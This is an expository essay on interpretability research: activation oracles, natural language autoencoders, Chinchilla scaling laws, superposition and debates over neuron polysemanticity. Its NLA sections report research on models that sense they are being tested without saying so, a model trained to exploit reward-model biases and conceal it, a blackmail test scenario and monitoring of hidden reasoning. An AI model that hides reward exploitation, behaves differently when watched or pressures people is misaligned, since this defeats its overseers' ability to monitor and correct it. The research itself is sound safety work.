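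*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the related concern that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answers on that. The answers would be correct but would add nothing for someone who already had the text. The paper proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions, but identifies a better training task as the likely source of the largest gains.

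### Turning activations into text and back

An oracle needs someone to think of the question, and someone to provide right answers for its training. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs neither. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The describer turns an activation h into a text z, and the *reconstructor* turns z back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the target model. Training tries to minimise the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and the main score is

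FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average, and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes short analyses of pieces of text. The describer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. This brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, the describer tries different texts and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original activation. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

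The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without the first stage, some early runs produced gibberish that still improved the score. The first stage also affects the vocabulary of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, and they acknowledge that this "leads the witness". So if an NLA describes a model as suspecting or planning something, those words are little evidence that the model has anything like human thoughts, though the specific content might still be informative.

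In several cases it was sound to describe a network this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found some in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

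In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. This resembles the swaps researchers use to test circuits, and suggests the text had captured something the model was using. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

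The most important use so far is detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's reports changed when the suspicion ought to. They counted a transcript as "aware" if the NLA's text for any of 50 tokens taken from it mentioned a test. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Reports of suspicion became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and generally less frequent when they made the prompts more realistic.

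Changes in the rate are better evidence than the rate itself. The researchers put the false-alarm rate at 4% because the NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The true rate could easily be higher, since a rate of 10% would produce two or fewer flags in 50 sessions about one time in nine. They also warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

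### How a false description can score well

NLAs often make false claims about the text the target was processing. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading NLAs for themes.

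The reward allows such errors because a description can identify something without being true of it. "The man with the stolen umbrella" may lead you to the right man even if he bought the umbrella. Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a text shows only which activation the text identifies. A faithful explanation must also correctly describe how that activation helps produce the output, which the experiment on Dallas and Sacramento tested.

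*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether changing one claim in each explanation to a false one made it harder to match the explanation to its activation. Given 40 activations, a model picked the matching one 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% with the falsified ones. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while an explanation of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

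The penalty is so small because the reconstruction already misses its target by some distance, and the false claim moved it almost at right angles to that miss. Someone 100 metres north of a house who steps 5 metres east is still only about 100.1 metres from it. The training signal therefore penalises one wrong detail much less than a description of the wrong activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

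It is unclear whether more training makes false claims more or less common. In their Claude models, the rate stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that in open models the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more and more unsupported detail. Its remedy rewards a text for distinguishing between distributions of possible activations, not just for reconstructing one activation. This kept most of the usefulness while limiting the false detail. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell if training went on for long. The paper also extended NLAs to use activations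 from several layers and positions, and found ways to reduce their false claims. Developers who tracked only the reconstruction score would miss these problems.

### Who describes the describer?

A describer is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. If people need a meta-model to understand the target, they seem to need another to understand the describer, and so on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their describer is a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the describer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Simpler tools such as probes have less capacity to add information that isn't there, though they can miss information that is stored in a complicated way.

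More models of the same kind do not end the regress. The reconstructor learned alongside the describer, so the two may share mistakes. Language models also did much of the grading in these studies, although people checked samples of it. (For mentions of testing, they agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 texts.)

Starting the describer as a copy of the target makes it more likely to know what the target knows, but it may then draw on its own memory when it describes the target's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from fake documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents described a fictitious Oxford study, and the model learned to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. The NLA sometimes named the study, although its own training texts never mentioned it. Because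 the NLA began as a copy of the model that had read the documents, it may have remembered the study from them. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it seriously weakens the claim that the model was thinking about the study when it wrote a particular answer.

The regress is harmless where people can test a claim without trusting the describer. The faulty training data, for example, existed regardless of what the NLA wrote. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes such tests easier by using artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, so researchers know exactly what each activation should contain. But these tests only cover claims about content, and the paper explicitly excludes the question of whether an explanation describes what the model goes on to compute.

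Claims about what a model believed or intended are the hardest to test, and they are also the reason for building these tools. To judge these claims, people mostly have to rely on a describer's record on other claims. That record is a good guide only if the new claims resemble the old ones, and identifying the topic of a Korean chronicle is not much like identifying a motive.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

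On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. The team now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what Lindsey calls model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

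Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers can learn less than before from what models write while reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. There have also been more incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers. These investigations often turn on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. (The quotation marks are Lindsey's.)

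A describer used for monitoring can get many details wrong and still be useful if it raises more alarms when something is wrong, because people can check each alarm by other means. But an investigation of a single incident may depend on one specific claim, such as whether the model knew that the computer it attacked was real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only about the text a model was reading, not about what the model knew or thought. Investigators would therefore need separate evidence, for example from rerunning the episode with that one fact changed.

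## Do small and simplified models of learning carry over to large systems?

Training a large language model costs many millions of dollars, so developers can't train dozens of versions to see which works best. Instead, they experiment on small networks or analyse simplified ones mathematically, and infer how a large one will turn out. The resulting meta-model describes how networks learn, not what one finished network does. How far to trust it depends on what connects the small or simplified network to the large one, which may be a trend that has held so far, a mechanism they share, or just a resemblance.

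### A formula for loss

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They summarized the results in a formula, the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on new text, where the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. With α = 0.34, doubling N shrinks the second term by about 21%, and halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

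The researchers then built a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With their published constants, the law predicts a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.94

This corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or about 14%, for the correct token.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and found that the published formula did not fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants so much that predictions were noticeably off. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow. They would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500.

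The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla. The last two rows show the best way to spend the same computing power, which is roughly proportional to N × D:

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss (before rounding the parts) | 1.937 | 1.974 |
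| Best number of parameters | 32 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of training tokens | 3.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The two predictions of loss differ by only 2%, but a developer who used the published constants would build a 32-billion-parameter model, less than half the size given by the refitted constants. The refitted size is close to Chinchilla's and agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. By the refitted law, the smaller model's loss would be only about 0.007 higher than the best model's. Because loss changes so little with model size near the best size, small errors in the measured losses can shift the estimate of that size a long way.

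### How far can the curve go?

Many developers avoid fitting the whole formula. For each of several computing budgets, they train models of a few sizes, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic errors in this method. The real curve is only roughly a parabola, and when α and β differ it rises more steeply on one side, which can shift the fitted parabola's lowest point away from the true one. The paper finds signs of such errors in well-known studies, though it can't establish their exact size.

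The form of the law is also in dispute. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In an earlier law, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, the effect of extra data depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches and tests the result on Farseer, a large collection of training runs. On the full collection, the Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.995, but its error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The new law's error was 0.41 inside the range and 2.32 far outside it.

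When the researchers fitted both laws to a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the new law was much better far from the data (1.57 against 9.82). After they applied a modification to both laws, the Chinchilla law was better in the same far region on the full collection (0.79 against 1.55), while the new law kept a smaller lead on the L-shaped selection (5.87 against 7.84). An excellent fit therefore doesn't establish which formula to extrapolate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this an example of the Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data about equally well. It also cites Delphi, a project whose scaling laws extrapolate 300 times past the fit, which shows that long extrapolations don't always fail.

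All these forecasts rest on an observed trend. Nobody has shown that the mechanisms of learning must produce this formula with these constants, and the trend reflects how the networks were trained as much as it reflects networks in general. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, roughly threefold. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier experiments' learning-rate schedules, which had not matched the length of each run.

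### Loss and ability

A good forecast of loss would not answer most questions about what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If its success rate per step rises steadily from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its success rate on the whole task goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Someone who measured only whole-task success would see what looks like a sudden new ability. In this case, a forecaster who knew the success rate per step could still predict the jump.

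Rare skills are harder, because they barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing a certain kind of chemistry, and the probability the model gives those tokens rises from 5% (a loss of 3) to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the gap between the two predictions for Chinchilla. A model could therefore master this chemistry without a visible bend in the loss curve.

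In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task about judging past decisions without hindsight, where earlier models had got worse as they grew. The Chinchilla law has no terms for what developers do after the initial training, such as rewarding correct answers or letting a model reason for longer.

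### Infinitely wide networks

Another strategy is to start from a network so large that its behaviour becomes simple, just as physicists treat a gas as containing infinitely many molecules. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 how to do this for neural network training.

Suppose a network h learns from examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by taking very small steps that reduce the squared error. Its output for any input x then changes at the rate

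−Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

K is the *neural tangent kernel*. K(x, xᵢ) is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's effect on the output for x multiplied by its effect on the output for xᵢ. It measures how much correcting the network on xᵢ changes its output for x. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change, which makes the equation very hard to solve. With suitable scaling, K stops changing as the layers become infinitely wide. Mathematicians can then work out the whole course of training, including which errors disappear quickly and which slowly.

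A tiny example shows why K settles down. Let the network be h(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼbⱼx, with m hidden neurons, and train it to output 1 when x is 1. Every weight starts at 1 or −1, in a combination that makes the output 0. Here K(1, 1) is (1/m) Σ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²), which starts at 2. One gradient step with a step size of 0.5 changes each weight by 0.5/√m and brings the output to exactly 1:

| Hidden neurons | Change in each weight | K after the step |
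|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.00005 |

The wide network learns the task through a huge number of tiny weight changes, so each neuron responds almost exactly as it did before training. The limit therefore removes *feature learning*, the process by which hidden neurons come to detect useful things such as edges, faces or names. The network can only recombine the random features it started with. Researchers who study circuits mainly want to explain feature learning.

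Making a real network larger doesn't by itself bring it closer to this limit. If we replace 1/√m with 1/m in the example, each weight has to change by 0.5 however wide the network is, so the neurons keep learning. Greg Yang and colleagues developed a limit of this second kind for practical use. In 2022 they tuned training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and transferred them to one with 6.7 billion. For both limits, the reason to apply results from small networks to large ones is a mathematical argument that they share a mechanism. This is a stronger reason than a trend, but it holds only for networks that meet the argument's conditions.

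### The toy model of superposition

Researchers can also keep feature learning and shrink everything else. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 to explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial data. Unlike the toy surrogates that Páez defends, this toy model doesn't imitate any particular network.

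Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is usually 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

z = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀz + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x̂, giving more weight to features the researchers marked as important.

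The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. Let the hidden number be z = x₁ − x₂, with b = 0, so the outputs are ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then z = 0.8 and the network correctly returns (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, z is negative and the network is right again. It fails when both are active, returning (0.2, 0) for the input (0.8, 0.6).

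Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active at the same time. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and both are equally important. The average squared error with sharing is p²/3. Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the second gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, so sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error with sharing is about one-ninth of the error without it.

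Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement *superposition*. With five features and two hidden numbers, their network stored only the two most important features when features were always active. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the drawback with an example in which "dog" and "heart" are active together and the network may treat the combination as "apple".

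These results show that training can produce superposition. Concluding that large language models use it requires assuming that they resemble the toy model in the relevant ways. They plausibly do in some respects, since there are more concepts than neurons and most concepts are absent from most sentences. But the toy model differs in that its features are mostly independent and its only task is to copy its input. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes Elhage and colleagues as saying that their best validation was to check whether the toy model's predictions matched observations of polysemantic neurons.

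That validation is indirect. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, if one neuron stores the sum of two features and another stores their difference, both neurons respond to both features.

The hypothesis was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders and transcoders, because if networks combine unrelated concepts, researchers have to separate them before studying anything. These tools had scaling problems of their own. Astral Codex Ten recounts that methods which had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and that different teams mapping the same model got different results.

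### Did researchers misread the neurons?

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. People had considered whether it detects something the two share. *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that this can be tested, because a neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets. It reports that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars.

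In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence and that the neuron detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes suppress it. A later revision of Cammarata's essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

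It is easy to go too far in looking for a common theme after seeing the examples. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and warships, and suggests the link might be that all of them are produced in Italy. An inventive observer could probably find a link between the items on almost any list. The V shape is a better explanation because it applies to new images, such as the train, that nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars".

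Cammarata also reinterprets the main example of a circuit in superposition, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published example with the right structure. This removes a striking piece of support for the toy model as an account of InceptionV1. The reinterpretation is weaker evidence about language models, where other researchers have since reported superposition.

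The essay proposes *recursive generalisation* instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron learns during training to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call its meanings unrelated. Researchers can check whether this happens in real networks by comparing copies saved during training. The neural tangent kernel limit leaves out this kind of change.

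In the essay's most useful experiment, Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all were broadly legible. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If lack of space made networks pack unrelated things together, the smallest versions should do this most. The result counts against arbitrary packing, but less against the toy model as a whole, because Elhage and colleagues also found that features that tend to occur together can merge when space is short.

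### What the 90% measures

Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% have no explanation yet. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing, and should be used only as a rough guide.

The older figure people compare it with, about 1.7%, comes from Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which studied a different model, GPT-2 XL, with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, and the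 sample can't separate them. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Researchers can avoid the argument about definitions by testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Goodfire published in November. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a judge model used it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

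These tests go well beyond finding a theme in a list of examples. But random text is an easy contrast, so a judge could do well with the description "Colorado" even if the neuron had a second, rarer meaning. The paper's appendix describes a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Its descriptions also work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue matter most. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, its loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. However, under the scaling law with the refitted Chinchilla constants, one would expect about the same increase from training a model with a sixth of the computing power. The comparison is rough because those constants describe a different family of models, but the weak activations may well contain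 something useful.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. The questions look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the answers are John the Ripper and the apostle John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result comes from a different group, model and method, and it supports part of Cammarata's view.

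Other results are less favourable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently responded to others too, although different concepts tended to activate them to different degrees. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, report that polysemantic structure is not random and carries over between models with different designs and training. We would expect this if neurons group things for a reason, but it could also happen if the networks learned from similar text and packed together things that rarely occur together. The paper calls the shared associations stable but not fully intelligible, so a neuron's grouping could have a reason that people can't follow.

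### From single neurons to whole networks

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is a share of neurons, not of the network's workings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. Both numbers could be right, because researchers could understand most individual neurons without understanding how they work together.

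In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. That was a fair description of the essay's more speculative claims in October, but experiments published in November tested several of them. Cammarata accepts that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Nanda worries most about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but a description that predicts when one neuron is active doesn't necessarily predict what it does alongside another. A layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, too many to test by hand, and an analysis that treats each neuron separately would miss any effect that appears only in combination.

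## Does an accurate account of a model tell us about the world?

If researchers understood how all of a network's neurons work together, they would know how the network reaches its answers. But scientists who train a network on a disease or a planetary system usually want to learn about the disease or the planets. In the diabetes study that Oh discusses, researchers used the network only to find out what goes wrong in the pancreas.

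*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) distinguishes understanding *of* a model, which is knowledge of how the model works, from understanding *with* a model, which is knowledge of the phenomenon that someone gains by using the model. If f is the phenomenon, h the network and g the account of the network, the question is whether a true g and an accurate h together reveal how f works.

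### Opacity or missing evidence?

Sullivan argues that we can learn a lot about a disease even from a network that nobody understands, and begins with a model that is easy to understand. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put with only 30% of its neighbours like itself.

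Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without any racist institutions. A *how-actually* explanation would give the reason real cities are segregated. That requires evidence that people really do move because of such preferences, and researchers found only limited evidence of this about 20 years later. Studying the program more closely would not have provided that evidence. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*.

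Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link is weaker.
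- One guesses from photographs on dating sites whether people are gay. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. But it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for such photographs, and other evidence counts against the theory. Here the link is very weak.

Sullivan concludes that opacity can't be what limits our understanding of the phenomena, since it is the same in all three cases. The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because critics of the third network needed to know that it used grooming. Sullivan partly accepts this, and says that people need at least a rough idea of what a network relies on.

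In later work, Sullivan argues that we can learn about the world from a network that doesn't resemble it, just as we can from Schelling's highly idealised "toy" model. A photographic negative doesn't look like its subject, but anyone who can convert the colours can learn as much from it as from an ordinary print. Similarly, people need a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, reply that the model's accuracy can't provide this key, so it has to come from another source.

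### What accuracy and faithfulness leave out

Oh and Jin ask what follows if a network predicts well and its explanation is faithful. By the *structure* of a phenomenon they mean its causes and mechanisms, and what would happen if something changed. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reliability depends on how well the outputs of h match the outcomes of f.
2. Faithfulness depends on how well g describes h.
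3. Neither comparison uses any information about the structure of f.
4. So two networks can have the same scores for both, even if only one of them works the way the phenomenon does.
5. So no combination of the two scores can establish a claim about the structure of f.

The argument applies even when both scores are perfect, so improving them doesn't answer it. Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases. In each successive case, the network agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range.

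### X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from one of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. As Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), using separate sources lets a network learn to recognise the datasets instead of the disease.

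The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show the left or right side of the body.

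To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the negative image more than the markers did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image more.

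The maps therefore correctly showed that the network used the markers. But they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, and did not show that only the lungs had anything to do with the disease. To tell the difference, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

### A shortcut that works everywhere

Testing at new hospitals revealed the model's reliance on markers because those hospitals used different ones. Such tests may not reveal other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both of their datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. When they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

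Oh and Jin ask us to suppose that a patient's position and disease went together in every hospital that anyone could test. A network that used position would then make the same predictions as one that used lung damage, so they would score the same on every accuracy test. A sick patient lying like a healthy one would show which network used position, but by assumption no such patient turns up. To tell the networks apart, someone would have to edit an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either approach requires some knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice.

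This case is partly hypothetical, since DeGrave and colleagues found the pattern in only two datasets. It also shows why faithful explanations are useful. The two networks are equally accurate, but a faithful explanation would show that one uses position and the other uses the lungs, and any doctor would know which to distrust. But scientists hope to make discoveries where nobody yet knows which features matter, and there an explanation that identified an unfamiliar feature could be revealing either a breakthrough or a shortcut. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly notes that a network that makes good predictions may have found a real cause, a stable correlation or an accident of its training data, and that tests on similar data may not distinguish them.

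### A perfect predictor

Now suppose that a network is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts. Oh and Jin argue that its inner workings could still differ from those of the phenomenon. A lamp with three switches illustrates this. The lamp is on when a and b are both closed, or when c is closed, and an electrician could wire it in two ways:

- Put a and b one after the other, and give c a separate wire that bypasses both. This gives "(a and b) or c".
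- Use a double switch for c, with one half bypassing a and the other half bypassing b. This gives "(a or c) and (b or c)".

The lamp behaves the same under both wirings. A network could predict it perfectly for all eight settings by first computing "a and b", and a circuit diagram of the network could describe that step correctly. Neither the predictions nor the diagram would reveal how the lamp is wired. A voltmeter attached at the point between a and b would reveal it, because with only c closed, that point is live in the second wiring and dead in the first.

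Someone who inferred the first wiring from the network might be right. But Oh and Jin would call this luck, because the network and its explanation would still have scored perfectly if the electrician had chosen the other wiring.

Their conclusion is slightly too broad because they count facts about what would happen under changed conditions as part of a phenomenon's structure. We can learn such facts from a perfect predictor of the lamp, for example that opening a makes no difference while c is closed. The only thing we can't learn from it is what happens between the switches and the lamp. Scientists seldom learn even this much, because they can rarely try every input and often have to rely on records of cases they did not control.

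Research on planetary orbits provides a similar, real example. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, but showed little sign of relying on Newtonian mechanics when tested on how it extrapolates. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares such a network to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, rather than to Newton, who explained them by forces. A scientist who inferred the laws of motion from the transformer could describe it accurately and still get the physics wrong.

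### Could the network's design guarantee the right structure?

One response is to build causal knowledge into the network. If its design forced every prediction to pass through a measure of lung damage, the network could not use a patient's position instead, and a faithful explanation would describe a step that also occurs in the disease.

Oh and Jin accept this but point out that the structure came from the designers and was not discovered by explaining the network. The constraint also fixes only the large steps, so the network might still measure lung damage by a calculation that corresponds to nothing in the body. A constraint that specified every detail would leave nothing to learn.

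This argument is right about where the structure comes from, but designers don't have to be certain of a constraint before they use it. They can build rival constraints into several networks and see which ones predict well under new conditions. Accuracy can then be evidence about structure, though not proof. Suppose that 5% of networks trained on some phenomenon share its structure, that all of these pass a hard test under new conditions, and that 20% of the others pass too. A network that passes then has about a 21% chance of sharing the structure, up from 5%. Oh and Jin could fairly answer that this calculation requires knowing the 5% and the 20%, which neither score provides.

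Scientists face the same difficulty with models they write by hand. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, give the example of formulas for the density of a dark matter halo at each distance from its centre. Physicists know exactly how each parameter changes the density curve, but can't explain why the curve has that shape. Large networks differ in that scientists often have to work to find out even what the model computes.

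### Is a good record enough?

Another reply is that we often trust instruments without knowing how they work. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends *computational reliabilism*, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) set out for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true, even if nobody has traced how it produced them.

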